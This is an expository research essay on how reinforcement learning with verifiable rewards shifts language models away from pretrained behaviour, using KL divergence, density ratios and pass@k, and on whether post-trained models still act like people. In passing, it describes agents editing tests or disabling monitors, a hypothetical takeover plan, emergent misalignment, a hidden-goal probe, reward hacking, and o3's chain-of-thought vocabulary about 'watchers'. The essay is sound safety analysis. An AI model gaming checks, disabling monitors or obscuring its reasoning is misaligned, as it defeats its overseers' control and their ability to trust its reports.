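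Small differences per token are therefore compatible with a large change in behaviour. The opening determines what kind of text the model writes next, and the pretrained model can already continue each kind. Wang and colleagues also found that different openings lead the model to refuse or comply with requests, so a shift in one or two tokens may matter for safety as well as mathematics. The pretrained Olmo did not learn its reasoning only from people, because its training data included synthetic reasoning traces, 83 percent of which began with "Okay".

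### Why the model can stay close without a penalty

DAPO has no KL penalty, yet it left most predictions almost unchanged. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written. On-policy training can only reinforce solutions the model already sometimes produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards text it would almost never write.

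*RL's Razor* tested this explanation with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions. Two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as two methods that learned from fixed responses, but with smaller KL divergences from the starting model. One of the on-policy methods learned only from correct answers, so its smaller divergence did not come from punishing mistakes. The paper also proves that, under idealized conditions, on-policy training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence among those that always succeed. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, so the theorem describes only a tendency in real models.

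Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it, then measured how much accuracy the models gained on the target task and lost on other tasks. The results were similar, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the researchers collected fresh responses from the model at the start of each pass through the data. On-policy data seems to preserve old abilities better than the penalty does.

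But a model can preserve its old abilities and still develop new behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence averaged over the starting model's outputs. This direction of the divergence does little to discourage new behaviour. The starting model had also already been through post-training, so the results don't measure its earlier shift from human text.

The tendency to stay close also depends on the algorithm. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLRT, a method designed to encourage more original solutions. RLRT gives a second copy of the model a correct solution to each problem. When the ordinary copy solves the problem without this help, RLRT gives extra weight to the tokens to which the informed copy assigned lower probability.

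The researchers compared RLRT with GRPO and with RLSD, which rewards agreement with the informed copy, on 30 problems that the starting model usually failed. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, GRPO and RLSD kept about 80 percent of the starting model's top candidates, but RLRT kept about half of the starting model's top 20. RLRT was also more than ten times as likely to give the highest probability to a token that the starting model had given a probability below one in a thousand. If such a token reaches a probability of one half, its density ratio is over 500.

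This departure from the starting model came with better results. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 22.5 percent accuracy on the 2024 AIME with RLRT and 15 percent with GRPO. The closeness that other studies measured may therefore not last if developers adopt methods that explore more.

### From tokens to whole trajectories

Token log ratios add up over a trajectory, and a token contributes one nat if training makes it about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 38 tokens in the SimpleRL experiment and the 280 in the DAPO experiment contributes exactly one nat, and ignore all other tokens. The trained model would then be e^38, or about 3 × 10^16, times as likely to produce the response in the SimpleRL experiment, and e^280, or about 4 × 10^121, times as likely in the DAPO experiment.

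Ideally we would measure this instead of assuming it. *Sparse but Critical* does not report the KL divergence for whole responses, but we can estimate it roughly from the swap experiments, because the researchers swapped tokens only where the JS divergence exceeded a known threshold. When two distributions are fairly similar, their KL divergence is about four times their JS divergence.

For SimpleRL on the 2024 AIME, inserting the trained model's tokens involved about 75 positions with a divergence above 0.03, including positions where both models chose the same token. Multiplying the number of positions by four times the threshold gives 9 nats. The reverse experiment involved 51 positions above 0.05, which gives 10 nats. For DAPO, the same calculation gives 131 nats from 410 positions above 0.08, and 62 nats from 258 positions above 0.06. These estimates may be too low because the actual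 divergences exceeded the thresholds. But the researchers had removed unlikely tokens from the distributions, which could distort the estimates in either direction, and the responses were mixtures of both models' writing.

Other published results give firmer lower limits. Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the probability of the reasoning opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Classifying responses only by whether they have that opening gives a divergence of at least 0.68 nats for Olmo-3-7B and 1.2 nats for Qwen3-14B. Gains in accuracy also imply lower limits. SimpleRL raised the share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME from 8.2 to 25.5 percent, and DAPO raised it to 44.8 percent. These gains require average divergences of at least 0.13 and 0.48 nats, respectively.

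| What the comparison counts | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, assuming one nat per changed token | 38 nats; ratio 3 × 10^16 | 280 nats; ratio 4 × 10^121 |
| Exact wording, estimated from the swap thresholds | 9–10 nats; ratio about 10^4 | 62–131 nats; ratio 10^27 to 10^57 |
| Correct or incorrect answer | at least 0.13 nats; ratio 3.1 | at least 0.48 nats; ratio 5.4 |

The first two rows convert a KL divergence in nats into a ratio by raising e to that power. Since the divergence is an average of log density ratios, some responses must have a density ratio at least this large, and the maximum could be much higher. The last row compares average accuracies, and the ratio for a hard problem could be much larger.

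Even the estimate of about 10 nats for SimpleRL is too large for a KL-based guarantee, since a divergence of that size does not by itself rule out a one-in-a-billion event becoming more likely than not. This does not mean that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made any catastrophe likely.

A developer who measures the shift directly from both sets of weights should keep the signs of the log ratios, because tokens that become less likely offset those that become more likely. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the distribution of signed differences had a positive tail for text by the trained model and a negative tail for text by the pretrained model. Distributions of unsigned measures, including KL divergence, looked almost the same for both. The tokens whose probability rose most included "wait", "think", "combine" and "simplify".

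### What the arithmetic overstates

Ratios like 10^121 compare exact wordings, but a model can change its wording without changing its plans, as the bound for outcomes showed. In the swap experiments, most of the pretrained model's substitutes were plausible in context, and many would have meant the same to a human reader.

But we can't discount every swap between near-synonyms. Inserting the pretrained model's tokens into the trained model's responses brought accuracy down to the pretrained model's level, even though many of the swaps looked harmless. Two phrases can mean the same to a person but lead the model to different continuations. An evaluator therefore has to compare the plans or results that follow a swap, not just the tokens themselves.

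Conversely, a small total divergence can hide a complete change in outcome. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key, where a response is rewarded for matching the majority of the model's own answers. Because a penalty on each token adds up over the response, the model can gain this reward with the least penalty by changing only the few tokens of the final answer. The reasoning can look almost unchanged while the model learns to give the same answer regardless.

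### Comparing plans and outcomes

A better measurement would sort trajectories by what the model tried to do and what happened. For a coding agent, the groups might be fixing the bug, editing the tests, disabling a monitor and asking for help. The evaluator would run the trained and pretrained models on the same tasks and compare how often their trajectories fall into each group. Sorting only by whether the answer is correct would again mix honest work with hacks.

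We can measure how often a model uses a common plan by counting. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), which measured responses above the level of tokens, found that RLVR made a model's responses to a given prompt less varied in wording, logic and meaning. If a pretrained model divides its attempts evenly among ten plans and the trained model always uses one of them, the density ratio for that plan is only ten, even if the ratio for the exact text is much larger.

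Counting fails for plans that the pretrained model almost never tries. If none of 1,000 responses contains a plan, the evaluator can conclude only that its probability is probably below 0.3 percent. Yet the evaluator may still be able to estimate the ratio if the plan is common in the trained model. For any plan G,

P₀(G)/P(G) = average of P₀(x)/P(x) over the trained model's trajectories x that follow G,

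where P₀ is the pretrained model's distribution and P is the trained model's. Suppose the trained agent edits the tests in 1 percent of episodes, and the average over those episodes is 0.001. The pretrained model would then edit the tests in 0.001 percent of episodes, and training has made this plan 1,000 times as likely. The calculation combines all the wordings of the plan, so harmless changes of style cancel out.

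The average becomes unreliable when the two models' wording differs a lot, because a few trajectories that the trained model rarely writes can account for nearly all of it. The number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the divergence, so the estimate might be feasible at 10 nats but not at 100. A sample that misses those rare trajectories makes the pretrained model's rate look too low and overstates the shift, which is safer than understating it.

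The method also needs examples of the dangerous plan, because there is nothing to average if the trained model never carries it out during testing. The experiments with DAPO and SimpleRL used mathematics problems, with some checks on science questions, so they gave the models no opportunity to seize resources or disable oversight. A developer who wants to limit the density ratio for such plans has to measure it in settings where the model could carry them out.

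## Whether reasoning training selects old behaviour or adds new

A bound based on the density ratio can cover a plan only if the pretrained model gave that plan a nonzero probability. This is nearly always true, but if training raises a plan's probability from 10^−20 to almost 1, the ratio is about 10^20 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

Some researchers think RLVR selects old behaviour, so the model more often produces solutions that it found only occasionally after pretraining. Others think RLVR also adds solutions that the pretrained model would practically never have found. Selection could leave the density ratio in the hundreds or thousands, low enough for a bound to remain useful, while addition could make the ratio too large to measure.

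### What repeated sampling can detect

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a pass@1 of 0.1 percent and a pass@1,000 of 63 percent. To reduce noise, researchers draw n responses, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one:

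pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n.

If the pretrained model solves a problem with probability p and the trained model always solves it, training has made correct answers 1/p times as likely. The pretrained model needs 1/p tries on average to solve the problem, so the number of tries it needs is a rough guide to the density ratio between the two models.

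A failure to find any correct answer is harder to interpret because, as Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths*, finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The success rate is probably below 1.2 percent after 256 failed samples, and below about one in 5,500 after 16,384. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event this way would take billions of samples.

Common sampling settings hide rare outputs further. Many studies use a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each position. A response that contains a discarded token will never appear, however large k is.

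### Pretrained models catch up

The best-known evidence for selection is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

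In a controlled run, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty. After 450 steps, pass@1 on 821 similar test problems had risen from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

The starting models also solved almost all the problems that the trained models solved. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and its pretrained version solved those 19 and four others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

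Lucky guesses could explain some of the mathematics problems that pretrained models solve only after many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning. Among the school-level problems that the pretrained model solved less than 5 percent of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain successes in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

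Yue and colleagues also measured how well the pretrained model predicts the trained model's responses, using perplexity, which is low when the average token is easy to predict. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the pretrained model's own responses. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the pretrained distribution. This is decent evidence about typical text, but the test could miss a rare and decisive step, because a single token to which the pretrained model gives a one-in-a-billion probability raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only 2 percent.

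Distillation, in which a model imitates the reasoning of a stronger one, gave the opposite result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the original at every k tested. So even if RLVR only selects old behaviour, a model distilled first may have solutions that its pretrained version lacked.

### Getting the same results without training

If RLVR only selects existing behaviour, a better way of sampling from the pretrained model might work as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) raises the probability of each whole response to a power and rescales the results, which favours responses that were already likely. With a power of four, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no answer key, yet its accuracy with one try was on par with that of a leading reinforcement learning method and sometimes better. *Power-SMC*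 (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster. The paper also found that the method's pass@k keeps rising with more samples, whereas the pass@k of models trained by reinforcement learning levels off.

This kind of sampling usually makes rare outputs rarer, which would help a safety guarantee hold. But it acts on the probability of each exact wording, so it can make a rare plan more likely if that plan has few wordings. Suppose an ordinary plan has a million equally likely wordings, and a catastrophic plan has only one, with a probability of one in 1,000. Raising each wording's probability to the fourth power gives the catastrophic wording a weight of 10^−12 and the ordinary ones a combined weight of about 10^−18, so the sampler almost always picks the catastrophic plan. If the catastrophic wording had started at one in a billion, the sampler would almost never pick it.

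The method does less well on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues applied it to three pretrained models with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. On MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME, it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but the versions trained by reinforcement learning were still about 10 points ahead. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6 percent with the method, 10 percent with ordinary sampling and 23.1 percent after reinforcement learning. The share of AIME responses with no final answer also rose from 12 to 22 percent, so the sampler may have caused part of the failure.

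On easier problems, the fixed openings that Wang and colleagues tested are stronger evidence for selection. They chose each opening without an answer key, by listing openings that the pretrained model was likely to write and picking the one after which the model's answers agreed with each other most often. Starting with this opening improved accuracy about as much as 100 steps of reinforcement learning for Olmo-3-7B and 50 steps for Qwen3-14B, and further training with the opening fixed added little. Reinforcement learning made the openings only about 5 times as likely for Olmo-3-7B and 15 times as likely for Qwen3-14B, so a small density ratio can account for a large gain in accuracy.

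But a large ratio need not mean a new ability. Wang and colleagues repeated a late stage of Olmo's pretraining with the word "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. "Chicken" became a cue for reasoning, and MATH-500 accuracy when responses opened with it was 37.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent without the replacement. The probability of "Okay" in the usual opening fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10^−7, yet the model still reasoned well when the researchers supplied the word. If later training made "Okay" appear half the time, its density ratio would be about a million, even though the model already had the ability that the word triggers.

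### Problems that become solvable

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the usual counterexample to the claim that reasoning training only selects old behaviour. Its developers reported that their model solved problems on which the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, retested the released models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question.

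The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. On one set of hard graph-colouring problems, an earlier ProRL model succeeded 96 percent of the time with one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both solved every problem with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown.

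Some of the gains and losses are probably chance. A question that a model solves once in n tries, on average, has about a 63 percent chance of being solved at least once in n tries. If the same model made two sets of n tries, only one set would include a success about 47 percent of the time. ProRL's starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison doesn't measure how far either model is from a purely pretrained one.

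A falling pass@k can also hide newly solved problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the original model failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during RLVR, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly finds that progress on hard problems comes with forgetting easy ones. It also finds that the model's internal representations hardly change, so training mostly improves performance on easy problems.

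The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training exploits known solutions and narrows what the model can solve, while prolonged training explores and can widen it. In a 300-step run by Wu and colleagues, coverage of two hard benchmarks instead grew at intermediate checkpoints and ended below its starting level, though the run may have been too short to test the claim. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256, but a teacher guided the model on problems it could barely solve or not solve at all, so some of the new solutions came from outside the model.

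Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that the order of training stages explains much of the disagreement. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school-level mathematics problems from about 2 to 18 percent and also raised pass@32 substantially. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less for reinforcement learning to discover.

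Their results show that RLVR can widen the range of problems a model solves in 32 tries, but this is a modest standard for novelty. Raising the success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to one in ten increases pass@32 from 3 to 97 percent with a density ratio of only 100. Direct reinforcement learning was also less effective on competition problems without an additional 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text in pretraining. It failed on certain random seeds for some early checkpoints, and the reported results exclude those runs.

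### Chess moves from the tail

Chess allows a closer look because a program can list every legal move and calculate its probability. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to one billion parameters on games between people. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces made of possible continuations of the game, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best move at each step. They estimated each move's probability by averaging over 128 reasoning traces per position.

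On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already ranked in its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5 percent probability into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. They also checked whether training had simply raised the fine-tuned model's probabilities to a power, as the sampling methods do. That description fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied a lot between positions.

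A 5 percent probability is very high by the standards of a safety guarantee. A move that rises from 4 percent to 80 percent becomes only 20 times as likely, and a bound could easily allow for that increase. Pass@16 also stayed nearly flat for the larger models, so the discoveries did little to increase the number of puzzles they could solve within 16 tries.

On hard puzzles, training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already ranked highly, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Exact success conditioning would never do this, so a limit of 1/p derived from it may not hold in a real network, even when the check is perfect.

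### Skills and combinations of skills

Qu argues that the effect of RLVR depends on what the model can do beforehand, so the dispute has no general answer. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it has mastered the separate skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it to combine them, provided some attempts succeed. If it lacks a necessary skill, it probably needs other training first.

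Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. Each problem required two to four steps and used both operations. Three small models received different amounts of supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their success rates on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over 64 attempts per problem.

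| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

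The models that had learned both operations separately performed each almost perfectly but never combined them correctly on the new problems. Reinforcement learning helped only Gemma, because Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, according to its training logs. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate on the training problems before reinforcement learning was about one in 21,000. Its later rate of 47.6 percent on new problems would mean a density ratio of roughly 10,000.

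Gemma's result supports both sides. Training needed a few existing successes to start from, as the selection view predicts, but what Gemma learned from them carried over to problems it had never solved. Success conditioning on each problem separately would have changed Gemma's behaviour only on the six problems with successes. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one can greatly change the output probabilities on another.

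Qu used small models and an artificial task, and did not establish that measuring separate skills improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions. Yue and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the largest current models, which have had far more reinforcement learning.

### Ten bits or sixty-six

Some AI safety researchers compare the contributions of pretraining and RLVR in bits of selection, where each bit doubles the probability of success. Suppose random tokens would complete a task with probability 10^−100, pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, and RLVR raises it to 90 percent. Pretraining then contributes about 322 bits and RLVR about 10. By this measure, almost all of the model's ability comes from imitation.

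A guarantee relative to the pretrained model depends only on the last ten bits, which correspond to the rise in success rate from 0.1 to 90 percent. That rise multiplies the probability of success by 900, much as a quantilizer with q near one in a thousand would. If training worked by exact selection, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance under the pretrained model could rise to at most about one in a million.

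Over a long task, modest gains at each step multiply. If a pretrained model does each step of a twenty-step task correctly one time in ten, given that the earlier steps went well, it completes the whole task once in 10^20 tries. A model that does every step reliably is about 10^20 times as likely to succeed, a gain of 66 bits, even though no single step is new and each has become only ten times as likely.

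Measured by pass@k, this would be a new ability, since even 16,384 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Someone who inspected the steps would call it selection. Both descriptions are accurate, but the bound depends on the density ratio over the whole trajectory, and at a ratio of 10^20 a one-in-a-billion guarantee no longer limits anything.

If only finishing the twenty-step task earns a reward, reinforcement learning will have no successes to learn from. But the model could learn the same steps from shorter tasks. On two-step tasks, the pretrained model succeeds once in a hundred tries. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95 percent, the success rate on these tasks rises to 90 percent, a density ratio of 90. If the skill carries over, the model will also complete the twenty-step task 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 is about 0.36). The density ratio for that task is 3.6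 × 10^19, although the model never trained on it. A developer who measured only the training tasks would conclude that M was about 90.

### What each view implies for the guarantee

If RLVR mostly selects existing behaviour, a developer can estimate the ratio for ordinary tasks by counting how many tries the pretrained model needs to solve them. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest ratios of up to about a thousand for many problems. Ratios of that size would weaken a guarantee but not destroy it, provided the probability of harmful outputs rose no more than that of correct answers. The wrong chess moves show that training can also strengthen outputs that the check rejects. The falls in pass@256 suggest that selection may also remove rare but valuable habits that the bound relies on.

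If RLVR also adds behaviour, sampling cannot put a useful limit on the ratio for the new behaviour. The developer may still be able to calculate the pretrained model's probability for examples of it, but that probability could be as small as 10^−20. The bound is then useless for any outcome that depends on the new ability, and the developer needs a different reference distribution or another kind of guarantee.

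The twenty-step example suggests a partial remedy, separating what a model attempts from what it can achieve. A catastrophe can be rare in human conduct because few people attempt it or because those who do usually fail. Suppose one plan in a billion attempts a takeover that requires twenty steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. Successful takeovers then have a probability of 10^−29 under the reference. If training raises each step's success rate to 95 percent and leaves the rate of attempts unchanged, the probability becomes about 3.6 × 10^−10. The ratio for successful takeovers is again enormous, but the risk is still below one in a billion.

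A guarantee about attempts could therefore survive even a large gain in ability. It would count every attempt as a success and limit how much more often the trained model makes one. This guarantee is weaker than the original because people try to seize power far more often than they succeed.

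## Testing whether a post-trained model still behaves like people

A guarantee about attempts holds only if the trained model tries to do harm about as rarely as people do. To check this, a developer has to decide what it means for a model to behave like people. It could mean that the model writes the kind of text people write, that its choices follow the same distribution as people's, or that it acts as a person in its position might. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, an agent might explain in ordinary English that it has disabled a monitor to finish sooner, or it might reason in strange jargon and then do what a careful engineer would do.

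### Text that people might write

The test for text needs a predictor of human writing, normally the pretrained model. An evaluator calculates the probability this predictor assigns to each of the post-trained model's responses and to each human answer to the same prompts.

Text can be too predictable as well as too surprising. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it will almost certainly never occur. Its surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability, averages 0.51 nats per toss, whereas real sequences average about 0.67. The trained responses that Yue and colleagues examined had perplexities at the low end of the pretrained model's range, so they lean slightly towards being too predictable. For a safety guarantee, the evaluator also needs the post-trained model's own probability for each response, because the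 density ratio compares it with the pretrained model's probability.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions write less human-like text than their pretrained versions, and that they are worse at predicting how long people take to read a passage.

How much post-training changes a model's behavior depends heavily on context. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the text as if the request were a field in a computer notebook file, much as a pretrained model might, and wrote no poem. In their experience, post-trained models usually behave this way outside conversations, so a test on ordinary documents could miss most of the change in how the assistant writes.

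### Choices that match people's

Psychology experiments allow a more direct comparison because they record what people chose. Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see compounds such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for real words and another for invented ones. The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the response the person made.

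In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the pretrained version of a model predicted people better than the post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. Statisticians conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, so these gaps are small. But the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the pretrained models kept getting better at predicting people.

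Post-training must change which answers models favour, not just how certain they are, because a model's top answer matched people's responses less often after post-training. Greater certainty alone would worsen a model's predictions when people behave erratically, but it would not change how often the top answer matched. The gaps were largest in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases, and that reasoning training overwrites them by rewarding correct answers.

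Giving the model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, hardly helped, changing the fit by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. But Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier part of the collection, improved by 0.28 on tasks it had not seen. The loss therefore comes from what developers currently train for, and further training can reverse it.

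*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a much clearer gap in games that last several rounds. The study compared how well the pretrained and post-trained models in 120 pairs predicted 10,050 human decisions. For example, in the bargaining game, a person decides whether to accept a proposed split of some money, knowing that delay will shrink it. The table counts the pairs in which each version's predictions correlated better with people's decisions.

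| Game | Human decisions | Pretrained version better | Post-trained version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Pretrained models still won about five times as often whether both versions received plain text or the post-trained model's chat format, so the prompt format does not explain the difference. Telling the models to play selfishly or emotionally also made little difference.

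The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models were the better predictors of people's choices 4.1 times as often as base models in single-round games, and 2.2 times as often in choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had a history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes predictions towards what people ought to do, which works until people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges.

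Vision models provide another exception. *HumanDec* (2026) studied two pairs of models, each with one version post-trained to make decisions. After calibration, that version predicted people's image classifications better than its counterpart, though fine-tuning both on human choices usually narrowed the gap. One of the post-trained models still predicted better when the researchers removed the visual content, so part of its advantage came from how it tended to answer.

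These studies show that post-training makes models less like people on ordinary choices, but even a perfect score would not establish a safety guarantee. Binz and colleagues average their score over what people do, as pretraining does, so it barely penalizes behaviour that no person shows. Shapira and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one, and they accept models that put up to 20 percent of their probability, on average, on other responses, which could be anything. Their correlations would also stay the same if a model halved its probability of accepting every offer.

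### Conduct that a person might show

Conduct causes catastrophes, and it is the hardest of the three to test. An evaluator would have to put the model in a situation where it could gain by doing harm, and compare how often it does so with how often suitable people would. Few experimenters can offer volunteers a believable chance to sabotage a company, so the human rate is usually a guess. Much of the debate is therefore about what kind of thing post-training produces.

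According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines a character that the language model learned to simulate from text. The best evidence for this is the odd way that training generalizes. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also start to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The theory attributes both results to the sort of person who would write the code in each case. Someone who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious, but someone who adds them on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o, in which the internal feature that most strongly controlled this broad misalignment was also active on pretraining quotes from morally questionable characters.

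Anthropic goes further in its summary of the theory, calling human-like behaviour the default and saying it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

However, a character in human text may not behave like a real person. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it. A predictor of human text would give such a continuation a fair probability, even though no person has ever tried to turn the world into paperclips. Even if the persona selection model is completely right, it supports a guarantee about conduct only if training selects a character who behaves like an actual person.

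The character may also not explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe how training might add a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might switch to whichever character holds a user's attention. Each reply would sound like a person, but the overall pattern of replies would serve a goal that none of the characters has.

Some alignment researchers accept that imitation still supplies most of a model's abilities, as the count in bits of selection suggests, but expect reinforcement learning to dilute the niceness that comes with imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards a high score by any means, so they expect it to produce ruthlessness in proportion to its share of the training. They contrast today's reward hacking with Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which behaved very badly but in a recognizably human way and, they say,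 had no reinforcement learning. They do not know how fast the dilution happens. Critics reply that the share of bits is a poor guide to danger, because a goal may take far fewer bits to specify than all the facts a model has learned and still matter far more.

Others expect reinforcement learning to push a model's behaviour beyond that of any human character. Reinforcement learning alone has taken networks from random weights to superhuman play in chess and Go, so goal-directed behaviour does not need a human model. A language model starts with human characters, but enough training could combine and distort them until the result resembles none of them.

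The accounts differ most clearly about what should happen as reinforcement learning continues. If training only selects characters, misconduct should keep looking like familiar human or fictional vices. If training dilutes or replaces those characters, the pursuit of reward should increasingly drive the model.

### Readable reasoning and o3's odd vocabulary

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that much more training that rewards only the correctness of the final answer could make this reasoning harder to follow. Some researchers infer that if the reasoning is still readable, training has probably not transformed the model.

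Most of the reasoning in models' chains of thought is still readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models received high grades for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. The measure covers models' default reasoning, and the paper recommends separate stress tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

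OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the main exception. The Decoder describes a study in which o3 used words such as "illusions", "marinade" and "overshadow" far more often than they appear in ordinary web text, sometimes in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions". *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, traces some of this vocabulary through training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare early in o3's reinforcement learning, but later became more common and more often referred to whoever or whatever might be checking the model's work. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice the change, because each word looks normal by itself.

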